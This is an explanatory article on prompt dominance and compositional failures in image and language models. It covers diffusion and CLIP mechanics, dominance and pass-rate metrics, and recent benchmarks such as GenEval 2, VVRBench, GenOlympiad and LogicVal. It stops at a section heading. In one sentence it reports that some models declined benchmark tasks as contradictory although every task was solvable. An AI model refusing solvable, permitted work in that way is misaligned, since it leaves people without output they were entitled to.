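# Why one part of a prompt can dominate the output, and what this says about following specifications

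## What does it mean for one part of a prompt to dominate the others?

A prompt, the written request given to a generative model, often names several things, and the resulting picture or text sometimes leaves some of them out. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) gave the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" to two older versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, and generated five pictures with each. The Bavarian castle appeared consistently, but the drink coaster rarely did.

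One part of a prompt dominates when the element it requests appears consistently in the output while another requested element rarely or never does. Dominance is easy to confuse with other failures to follow a prompt, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how prompts affect a model.

### How an image model uses a prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes it in many small passes, called denoising steps, until a picture remains. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so changing the seed gives a different picture from the same prompt.

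The model receives the prompt through a text encoder, a network that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Each token's vector can also carry information from other tokens. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) explains that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the token "cat" picks up information from "blue" during encoding, which is how the model can match the colour to the right object.

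At each denoising step a second network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the text vectors, and estimates the noise. Its training consisted of adding known noise $\varepsilon$ to captioned images and shrinking the squared error of the estimate,

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ (in a compressed form that a decoder later expands into pixels) and $c(y)$ is the encoded prompt $y$. Nothing in this formula counts objects. The network learns to use the caption only so far as the caption helps it to guess the noise.

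The text vectors reach the picture through cross-attention. The network treats the developing image as a grid of patches. Each patch $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each token $n$ has a key vector $k_n$ and a value vector $v_n$. The patch gives each token a weight and takes in the weighted mix of values:

$$a_{i,n} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_n a_{i,n} v_n,$$

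with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The weights in a patch add up to one, so "castle" can gain weight there only if other tokens lose it. Across patches there is no matching rule. Suppose every patch gave "castle" a weight of 0.7 and "coaster" 0.1. The arithmetic would be perfectly in order and the coaster would have little influence anywhere. Chefer and colleagues point to exactly this gap: no mechanism ensures that every token gets attention from at least one patch.

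The order in which an image forms also matters, because denoising settles layout and overall shape first and texture last. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) shows this with the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The early steps produce a night scene with a moon, and later steps do not undo it, even though "midday" is in the prompt throughout.

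Newer image models have different components but work in much the same way. The model in *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a large language model as its text encoder and processes text and image tokens in one joint attention operation instead of using a separate cross-attention layer. According to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), the part of joint attention that runs from image patches to text tokens does the same job as cross-attention.

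### How a language model uses a prompt

A language model also first splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into vectors. Attention then lets each position draw on the positions before it, using the same kind of weights as above. At the last position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop, called next-token prediction, can produce a whole essay.

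A requirement such as "exactly three paragraphs" therefore has to work by repeatedly shifting probabilities until the text ends. Unless the model drafts and revises before it answers, no separate step checks the result against the requests. The probabilities also reflect the model's prior, which is what it tends to produce because of its training, before the details of the prompt come in. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o continued "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but a man who likes koalas presumably does not.

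The two kinds of model thus fail under different conditions. A diffusion model works over the whole picture at every step, while a language model commits to its text from left to right, so similar-looking failures may have different causes.

### Four failures that look alike

*Omission* means that a requested element is missing, whatever the cause. Stable Diffusion, asked for a yellow bowl and a blue cat, may draw only the bowl. Chefer and colleagues call this catastrophic neglect, which was very common in older models. Chang, Li and colleagues checked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 by hand for *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024). They found errors in 2.5% of pictures when the prompt had one object, 50.4% with two and 86.0% with three. Missing objects made up more than 93% of the errors for prompts with two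 or three objects.

*Attribute leakage* means that an attribute meant for one object shows up on another. For example, the prompt "a green apple and a red ball", from *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024), can produce a red apple and a green ball. Both objects appear, but attribute binding, the attaching of each attribute to its own object, has failed. *CoBind* (2026) distinguishes a swap of two attributes from the spread of one attribute over both objects. Below, "leakage" covers both.

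*Substitution of a typical default* means that something the prompt never mentioned replaces something it did mention. When Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked models for "a tea cup of iced coke" in *Lost in Translation*, the models usually drew the coke in a glass, because iced coke and glasses appear together in the training images. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) reports a smaller example, a white sink in place of a brown one. In Huberman and colleagues' more general account, concept A contradicts concept B "contextually" if training has tied A to a third concept C that cannot coexist with B. For example, training ties butterflies to flowers, so "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" tends to produce a butterfly on a flower.

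*Dominance* is the castle and the coaster.

These labels overlap. Omission describes a single picture, substitution describes what fills the gap, and dominance describes a pattern across a set of pictures, where one element repeatedly appears at the expense of another. The tea cup may well be a case of all three. Zhao and colleagues had five prompts written for each of 499 awkward pairs of concepts and drew four pictures per prompt. For 272 of the pairs, none of the 20 pictures was correct. Those pairs failed consistently, but not necessarily through dominance, since a picture could be wrong because the coke was missing, or because both things were there but muddled.

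The error rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1 have the same limitation. A model that dropped one of two objects at random, sometimes the bicycle and sometimes the donut, would produce just as many omissions, but neither object would dominate.

### Why one bad picture is not enough

The starting noise, which is set by a random seed, has a large effect on whether a picture comes out right. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw pairs of objects against various backgrounds. With seed 50, 14 of 16 pictures were correct, compared with only 3 for seed 23. The seed influences where objects land, and seed 23 tended to squeeze them into very small areas, where they often failed to form properly. In a larger test using pictures of four objects, with 480 pictures per seed, the best of five seeds was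 right 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%.

So a single picture of a castle without a coaster could be the result of an unlucky seed. Showing dominance takes several seeds, with the same item missing each time. Suppose a model always leaves out either the castle or the coaster, with equal chances. In ten pictures, the coaster would be missing at least seven times with a probability of 176/1024, about 17%, and all ten times with a probability of about one in a thousand. Jeong and Lee set the threshold at seven out of ten when they selected prompts for DominanceBench, their benchmark of dominance cases. Meeting that threshold is suggestive at best for any one prompt, but a large collection of such prompts is much harder to attribute to luck.

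For a language model, the equivalent of changing the seed is sampling several answers to the same prompt, or varying the wording and topic while keeping the competing requirements fixed.

### A score for dominance

To put a number on a picture, Jeong and Lee use a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which can answer questions about images. It answers $N$ yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. For a landmark, one of the questions is whether any part of it is visible in the image; for an object, whether its shape is recognizable. Let $C_1$ be the number of "yes" answers for the concept that may be dominant and $C_2$ the number for the other. Then

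$$\text{dominance score} = \frac{C_1 \times (N - C_2)}{N^2} \times 100.$$

This is the share of "yes" answers for the castle times the share of "no" answers for the coaster, on a scale from 0 to 100. With $N = 5$, which is the value they use:

- Five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster give 5 × 4 / 25 × 100 = 80.
- Three for the castle and two for the coaster give 3 × 3 / 25 × 100 = 36.
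- Five for each give 5 × 0 / 25 × 100 = 0. A coaster with the castle printed on it should land here.

A failed picture can also score 0. A picture of a dog, with neither castle nor coaster, scores 0 × 5 / 25 × 100 = 0. A plain coaster with no castle also scores 0, because the score measures dominance in only one direction. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which concept might dominate, and check $C_1$ and $C_2$ before treating a low score as success.

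Jeong and Lee count a picture as a dominance case if it scores above 36, the upper quartile of scores from 300 comparison prompts whose two concepts normally both appear. Roughly a quarter of the pictures from these unproblematic prompts therefore score that high too, which is one more reason not to read much into a single picture. The threshold is also rather low in some cases. Five "yes" answers for the castle and three for the coaster give 40, but few people would say that a coaster with three "yes" answers out of five had vanished. Still, the choice of threshold makes little difference to their collection, since 266 of its 300 prompts would qualify even at 60.

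The other worry is that the judge, Qwen2.5-VL, may mislabel images. On a sample of 300 images, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators for 85% of those from dominance prompts and 90% of those from the comparison prompts. This agreement is good enough for averages over many images, but less so for judging any single image.

### Per-constraint and joint pass rates

Researchers who test language models usually break the prompt into constraints, which are single requirements that an output either meets or does not, and count how many are met, rather than use a dominance score. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a sample prompt for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use only words of one to eight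 letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

Suppose a model writes three such essays. One meets all four constraints, and the other two meet three each. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints met, here 10 of 12, or 83%. The joint pass rate is the share of prompts for which every constraint is met, here 1 of 3, or 33%. In symbols, with $m$ prompts, $k$ constraints in each, and $s_{ij} = 1$ if the output for prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise:

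$$\text{per-constraint} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}.$$

Papers use different names for this pair of measures. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) calls them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. For images, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls them atom-level and prompt-level correctness, where an atom is one object, attribute, relation or count (such as "three").

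The joint rate depends on how failures overlap as well as on the per-constraint rate. With four constraints, each met in 90% of outputs, the joint rate is 60% if no output fails more than one, because 40% of outputs then contain a failure. It is about 66% (0.9⁴) if failures are independent, and 90% if the same 10% of outputs fail all four. Real models seem to do somewhat better than independence predicts. *ComplexIF* (2026) compared 14 language models with the independent prediction, and all of them exceeded it, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three, because failures cluster in hard tasks.

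Neither rate identifies which constraint lost, and for dominance that is the whole question. Here are three imaginary sets of ten pictures for the castle prompt, with every concept either plainly there (five "yes" answers) or plainly absent (none):

| Ten pictures | Per-constraint pass rate | Joint pass rate | Average dominance score, castle over coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle alone in all ten | 50% | 0% | 100 |
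| Castle alone in five, coaster alone in five | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Both in five, neither in five | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Only the set with a castle in every picture shows dominance. The pass rates don't distinguish it from the set in which some pictures show the castle and others show the coaster. The average dominance score does, but the mixed set still averages 50, well above the threshold of 36, so we also need to look at the results for individual seeds.

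### What a specification adds to a list

A specification is the full set of requirements that an output should meet, including which ones take priority when they conflict. Part of writing one is listing the right constraints. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) requires that every acceptable output satisfy each constraint and that no unacceptable output satisfy them all. The list "castle, coaster" fails the second requirement if the user wants a castle printed on a coaster, because an image of a coaster lying in front of a castle would also satisfy both constraints.

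But even a careful list can be impossible to satisfy. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test for models that work with video, includes sets of two or three constraints that can each be met alone but not together. Vasileva uses a simpler pair, which is to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". A model that breaks the first constraint and a model that breaks the second both score 50% when the constraints are scored separately and 0% when both must be met. A plain list gives no reason to prefer either output, unlike a specification that ranks the two constraints.

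Specifications also contain conditions, rules that apply only in certain circumstances. *Lens* (2026) reproduces an instruction sheet used by a language model that rewrites image prompts. The model receives a short prompt and metadata listing the required objects, counts, colours and positions. One rule on the sheet is: "If the raw prompt and metadata differ, follow the metadata." This rule sets a priority that applies only when the two differ. When they agree, counting the rule as passed would overstate how well the model follows instructions.

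Suppression is sometimes correct. If the prompt has a red bench and the metadata has a blue one, the metadata should override the prompt and the bench should be blue with every seed. Blue would then have a high dominance score over red, and the output would still be correct. No such rule applies to "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", and the castle and the coaster are compatible, so leaving out the coaster is a failure.

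## How often do current image models still lose part of a prompt?

The castle and the coaster came from two older versions of Stable Diffusion, and image models have improved a lot since. Current models rarely leave an object out of a short prompt, and they usually give each of two objects its own colour. They still fail often when one picture must meet many requirements, particularly exact counts and rules about whole groups of objects. How often they fail depends heavily on the prompts. GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 87% of the tasks in a test from September 2026 and 10% in another from October.

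### GenEval and benchmark drift

GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt released in 2023, became the standard test of whether an image model draws what a prompt lists. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, a colour, a count from two to four, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. The last category directly tests attribute binding. An object detector finds the objects, and CLIP is used to classify their colours. When GenEval came out, this automated marking agreed with human judgment on 83% of pictures.

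In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues tested whether the scoring software still worked. They ran the prompts through eight models, six of which also received longer, rewritten versions, and had three people judge every picture, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The software gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, a score of 44.8%, and the judges gave it 42.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, the software's score was 75.4% and the judges' was 93.1%. With rewritten prompts, the judges' score for Gemini rose to 96.7%, which leaves about 18 wrong pictures out of 553.

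The detector was the weak part. It had been trained on COCO, a set of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognise a well-drawn table from a newer model. It also mistook a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, for a bird. Kamath and colleagues call this problem benchmark drift. As models improve, their pictures become less like those the automatic judge can handle, and the scores become less accurate. In this case, drift also hid that the test had become too easy. By June 2026, *i1* (2026), a paper on an open image model, was reporting GenEval results "only for completeness".

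The 18 errors are spread over six categories, so even prompts with two coloured objects must usually produce correct pictures. This is a large improvement on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which made errors in half of its two-object pictures when Chang and colleagues checked them by hand.

### What happens as prompts get longer

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a harder benchmark, with 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements (objects, attributes, relations and counts). Templates fill in random words from a fixed vocabulary, so a ten-element prompt can be "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human annotators checked each image for each element separately.

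The best joint pass rate was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image, an open model by Alibaba, with rewritten prompts. The same model got 85.3% of the individual elements right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, working from the original prompts, got 84.4% of the elements and 31.0% of the whole prompts. Its results by length look like this, next to two other models and a simple prediction:

| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
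|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Prediction at 84.4% per element | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

The prediction treats failures as independent, so a model that gets each element right 84.4% of the time should get all three right 60% of the time (0.844³) and all six right 36% of the time. The prediction fits Gemini's results well up to six elements, so much of the fall comes from longer prompts having more elements to get wrong.

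From seven elements on, the model does worse than the arithmetic predicts. Each cell covers only 50 pictures, but across the four longest lengths, 27 of 200 pictures were correct, compared with a predicted 48. Longer prompts contain more counts and relations, which are harder, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. Based on Gemini's success rate for each kind of element, the flamingo prompt should still work 22% of the time. Individual elements seem to become harder to draw when there are many others.

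Success rates vary widely by type of element. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 99.0% of the requested objects, compared with 55.1% for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gemini also got 91.4% of the attributes and 86.7% of the actions (such as "chasing") right, but only about 70% of the positions and about 70% of the counts. The newer model therefore seldom leaves out an object, but it often draws the wrong number of objects or puts them in the wrong place.

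### Newer models on many requirements at once

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than these 2025 ones on pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. The scenes are simple enough for a short program to check every requirement from the pixels, which removes the problem of a drifting judge. The benchmark, VVRBench, has 10,000 tasks, sorted by a complexity score that grows with the constraints and the number of objects they cover. GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of the tasks overall, with 97.7% in the simplest fifth and 65.7% in the most complex fifth. The best model with downloadable weights, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19.2% overall.

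On a harder set of 720 tasks, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 solved 21.4% and GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3%. Averaged over seven commercial models, 95% of the constraints on an object's colour and shape were met, compared with 56% of those on touching and containment. Requirements that two groups have the same number of members were met in only 31% of checks. Models therefore mostly bind colours to the right shapes, even in crowded scenes, though coloured triangles are about the easiest case of binding.

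Li and colleagues also found some evidence that meeting many constraints together is partly a separate skill. When they trained an older model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on easy tasks only, its accuracy on VVRBench rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training on tasks as complex as the benchmark's raised it to 46.6%. They also tested the models on tasks more complex than any in the easy training set. With partial credit for each count, the easy training closed 79% of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model, but only 55% when every count in the picture had to be right.

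*InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 281 prompts for images closer to what people actually request, such as posters, receipts and technical diagrams. Every prompt combined four categories of requirements: text, attributes, layout and the links between items, such as prices next to the right products. An automatic judge scored each category from 0 to 100, and 90 or more counted as a pass. On average, the models passed a single category 33.4% of the time and all four together 11.3% of the time. GPT-Image-2 did best, passing all four on 55.9% of prompts. Of its 197 images with passing text, 40 failed in at least one other category.

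A pass mark of 90 is strict, and GPT-Image-2's average score was 93.6, so many of its failures were probably near misses. A near miss may still matter for a receipt, because one price beside the wrong product makes the receipt wrong.

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when requirements are impossible. Its requirements are written in formal logic, so a solver can determine beforehand whether any scene would satisfy them. The scenes contain three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders. The nine classes of constraint range from "a red object is in the scene" to "every cube object has a sphere object behind it" and comparisons between counts. Two of the researchers marked the objects in the generated pictures by hand, and the solver checked the result.

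Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Nano Banana Pro) satisfied 85% of the prompts with one constraint, 48% with three and 20% with six. The corresponding figures for GPT-Image-2 were 58%, 20% and 0%. The test included only 25 satisfiable prompts with three constraints and 25 with six. Gemini's 20% at six constraints represents five pictures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 39%. The decline is too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are imprecise.

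Two details of the set-up also lowered the scores. Every prompt also stated the total number of objects, so "one constraint" really meant two requirements. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total, GPT-Image-2's success on single constraints rose from 58% to 83%, so most of its failures on those prompts were miscounts. Gemini's success rose only from 85% to 89%. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-Image-2 at its low-quality setting and Gemini at a modest resolution.

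The models were instructed to draw an empty scene for the impossible prompts. Gemini did so 23% of the time, and the other three models almost never did. When the models didn't, they drew a scene that broke at least one constraint. The results give only the share of empty scenes, so they don't show which constraint was broken. Li and colleagues also noticed the opposite mistake in VVRBench, where Google's models sometimes declined tasks as contradictory even though every task had a solution.

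### GenOlympiad: prompts chosen because models fail them

For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for requirements that are hard in themselves, rather than making prompts harder by adding more elements. Examples include a compass on a boat whose needle points toward the setting sun, and 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The benchmark has 801 prompts covering nine kinds of ability.

GenOlympiad excludes requests that most of the image models used to select its tasks could handle, so a score of 24% does not mean that a model fails three out of four ordinary requests. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, drafted about 1,600 task ideas from examples that the researchers had written. The researchers then ran candidate tasks through five image models. They kept a task if at least two models scored some points, fewer than three got full marks, and the average was low (below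 35 out of 100, or below 60 with at least one model on zero).

Marking starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture has many dice in it, and one wrong answer gives zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model draws boxes or lines on the picture, such as a box around each die, and checks that they fit. A fixed program then counts or measures. The strict score is the percentage of tasks with every hard question right. This procedure agreed with human answers on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that needed boxes or lines, agreement was 91.5% with them and 68.4% without. If the vision-language model can't place them reliably, the task is left out of the image model's score, which happens more often with weaker image models.

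Among ordinary image models, Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score at 23.9, followed by ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro at 15.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 at 14.9. Hu and colleagues also tested two setups that used a language model. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the image. In the other, GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code drew the picture.

| Strict score | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code |
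|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbolic systems (circuits, molecules, sheet music) | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
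| Latent computation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Long-range consistency | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| All scored tasks | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Rewriting the prompts more than doubled the same image model's overall score, from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain by far was in "latent computation", which covers tasks like the dice, where the prompt gives the total and the model has to work out the faces. Presumably GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the answers and put them in the prompts, so the image model only had to draw an explicit list. If so, many of the original failures happened because the image model had not worked out what the prompt implied, rather than because it failed to draw what the prompt said.

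The effect of rewriting a prompt depends on the rewriter. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for the purpose, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve spatial reasoning, apparently because the image model can't draw some viewpoints even when they are described better. The strict score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5, and the score with partial credit barely changed.

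Drawing by code did best overall, at 40.5. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, which probably explains the high score for quantity. Drawing by code still failed more than half of the tasks, and the pictures were less attractive. GPT-6 Astra's pictures scored 4.61 out of 10 on an automatic measure of aesthetics, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's.

The ranking of the image models is less reliable than these comparisons. GPT-Image-2 was one of the five models used to filter the tasks, and each of the researchers' own example prompts exposed one of its typical failures. This probably lowers its score of 10.2, and possibly its successor's score too if the two share weaknesses. On the harder set in VVRBench the order is reversed, with GPT-Image-2.5 solving 21.4% and Nano Banana Pro 4.6%.

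### How this compares with ordinary requests

VVRBench's 720 harder tasks and GenOlympiad are deliberately difficult because they are meant to distinguish the best models from each other. The same is true of *LEVI* (2026), a curated challenge set on which GPT-Image-2.5 got full credit for 58.7% of tasks. By contrast, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) used prompts that reflect real design work. Professional annotators gave GPT-Image-2 an average of 8.96 out of 10 for alignment with the prompt, and gave the original Qwen-Image 3.04.

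The average rating makes it unlikely that the best models usually ignore large parts of a normal request. It isn't a pass rate, though, because a picture with one wrong detail could still earn a nine. Together, these tests suggest that the best models get a short list of things and colours right almost every time, but are still likely to miss one requirement when a prompt has ten exact ones.

Google released Nano Banana 3 on 8 December 2026, after all of these tests. Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, describe it as the company's most precise image model and emphasise edits that hold up over several rounds.

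### Dominance, or only error?

Most of these results show that a model omitted part of a prompt or got it wrong, but they can't show that another part dominated. For example, a picture with six flamingos instead of seven is wrong, but no other part of the prompt has obviously dominated. GenEval 2, InfoSceneBench and LogicVal also used only one picture per prompt, which can't reveal a pattern across seeds.

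The success rate for objects is indirect evidence about dominance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws 99% of the requested objects in GenEval 2, so the castle-and-coaster failure, in which one object pushes out another, must be rare on those prompts. But GenEval 2 picks its objects at random from a list of 40 common ones, and a croissant is unlikely to dominate a sheep the way a famous castle dominates a coaster, so we can't assume the 99% holds for prompts like Jeong and Lee's.

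GenOlympiad's counterfactual prompts come closer to measuring this. One describes a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. A model that draws the team in tears has replaced the requested scene with a more typical one, and if it does so with every seed, the prior has suppressed part of the prompt. GPT-Image-2.5 passed 23.0% of these tasks, but a model can also fail them for other reasons, and the strict score doesn't separate those failures from the ones caused by the prior.

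Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 through the whole benchmark twice. The strict score was 14.9 and then 14.2, and 702 tasks got the same score on both runs, so random variation in the starting noise doesn't explain most of the failures. The scores don't show whether the same element goes missing each time, which would require looking at the individual answers.

*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests a case where words have too much influence: image models taking figurative language literally. For instance, a prompt might compare a runner to a cheetah (an invented example), and the model puts a cheetah on the track. On 40 such prompts, GPT-Image-2 scored 98.5 out of 100 when the questions covered only whether the things mentioned were in the picture, but 76.25 when the judge also considered whether they had the right role. Of 200 pictures from five models, 168 had a perfect score for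 presence. The literal cheetah therefore usually appears alongside the runner instead of replacing him, so it is an intrusion rather than dominance, and a checklist of objects would miss it.

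## Is part of the prompt already lost when the text is encoded?

An image model works only with the vectors that its text encoder makes from the prompt, so a failure could begin before the first denoising step. Many early models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, took their text encoder from CLIP. That encoder's weaknesses explain some of the swapped colours in their images, but explain missing objects less well. Newer image models use language models as encoders, which removed some of these weaknesses but not all of the failures.

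### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each works without access to the other's input. Each produces one summary vector. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *ABE-CLIP*, the model scores a match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. For a batch of pairs with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_j$, the loss for image $i$ is

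$$L_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. A mirror-image term compares each caption with all the images. The loss is low when an image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. CLIP's original batches held about 32,000 pairs.

Suppose both encoders only record which of the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" apply. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), as does its caption, "a red cube and a blue ball", so their cosine is 1. The caption "a red cube" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and its cosine with the picture is 0.71. A caption about a dog on a beach scores 0. The right caption scores highest, and the loss can get close to zero.

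The swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red ball", also becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). If both captions were in the same batch, they would get the same score, so the fraction in the formula could not exceed one half and the loss could not fall below ln 2, about 0.69. Training would push the encoders to record which colour belongs to which object only if a batch contained such a pair, and random batches of web captions rarely do.

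In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested this explanation by training small CLIP models from scratch. Their pictures showed two handwritten digits that varied in six attributes, including colour, size and rotation. They labelled 100 captioned web images to estimate how often real captions mention a second object and how many attributes they give, then matched both in their training captions. Their larger model, trained on these realistic captions with the larger batch size, picked the right caption over a swapped one 50% to 74% of the time, depending on the attribute. The most favourable captions raised this to between 98% and 100%.

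Captions that mention two objects but only some of their attributes were the most useful for training. "Blue circle and triangle" and "blue triangle and circle" contain the same words, so a batch of such captions has many pairs that differ only in word order. The architecture can therefore learn to bind attributes to objects, but ordinary captions rarely require it.

### Is CLIP a bag of words?

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered set of concepts. The usual test shows the model a picture with the right caption and a version with words swapped. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh repeated this test on three sets of computer-rendered scenes with two objects in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (2025). CLIP chose the right caption 50% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

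This may be because the encoders discard the pairing of colours and objects, or because each keeps it in a form that the other's vector doesn't match. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that receive the vector from only one encoder. For example, a probe might have to give the colour of the cube. If the vectors for "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" were identical, the probe could only guess between red and blue.

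The probes were at least 99% accurate on text vectors and at least 95% accurate on image vectors when tested on colour-object combinations absent from their training data. So each encoder keeps the information about which colour belongs to which object, at least in simple scenes, and the failure occurs when the model compares the two vectors.

A high probe score needs careful interpretation, however, because a network can retain traces of the pairing even if its training doesn't require them. As a check, the researchers also trained encoders only to report which attributes were present, and probes still scored 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. CLIP scored clearly higher on the same scenes, at 96% for images and 100% for text, but its margin for text is smaller than a comparison with guessing suggests.

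If the encoders had lost the pairing of attributes with objects, they would need retraining, but if the text and image vectors are only misaligned, a single matrix $A$ might be enough, replacing $\cos(u, v)$ with $\cos(u, Av)$. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix on right and swapped captions and left the encoders unchanged. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on one set of scenes and from 50% to 94% on another. Because the same matrix applies to every caption, it can't supply the information that a particular cube is red, so that information must already have been in the caption's vector.

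The repair is only partial on real photographs. It raised accuracy on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a benchmark of such photographs, from 62% to 74%. A version of CLIP with fully retrained encoders reached 75%, so retraining didn't solve the problem either. Gurung and colleagues object that the rendered scenes are too simple to settle the question, since one set has only three shapes and another varies only one kind of attribute.

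Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They trained a decoder to reconstruct captions from CLIP's text vector alone. With the larger of two CLIP encoders, it exactly reproduced 82% of captions like "an orange cat", 48% of those like "a cat and a dog", and 24% of those like "an orange cat and a brown dog". It often attached attributes to the wrong noun. Exact reproduction is a harsh standard, because one wrong word counts as a failure. But a single vector can hold these sentences, since the decoder recovered 93% of them, excluding captions with counts or negations, from an encoder that the researchers had trained for the purpose.

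The two results are compatible because the probe has the easier task. It picks one of eight colours for a familiar shape, while the decoder has to rebuild sentences with random and often odd pairs of nouns. CLIP's text vector seems to keep the pairing in easy cases and to lose it or make it hard to recover in harder ones. Compressing the whole prompt into one vector is part of the problem. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), matching was nearly perfect when phrases such as "large red rubber sphere" each had their own vector, but merging several objects into one vector removed that advantage.

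### Why CLIP's failure doesn't carry straight over to pictures

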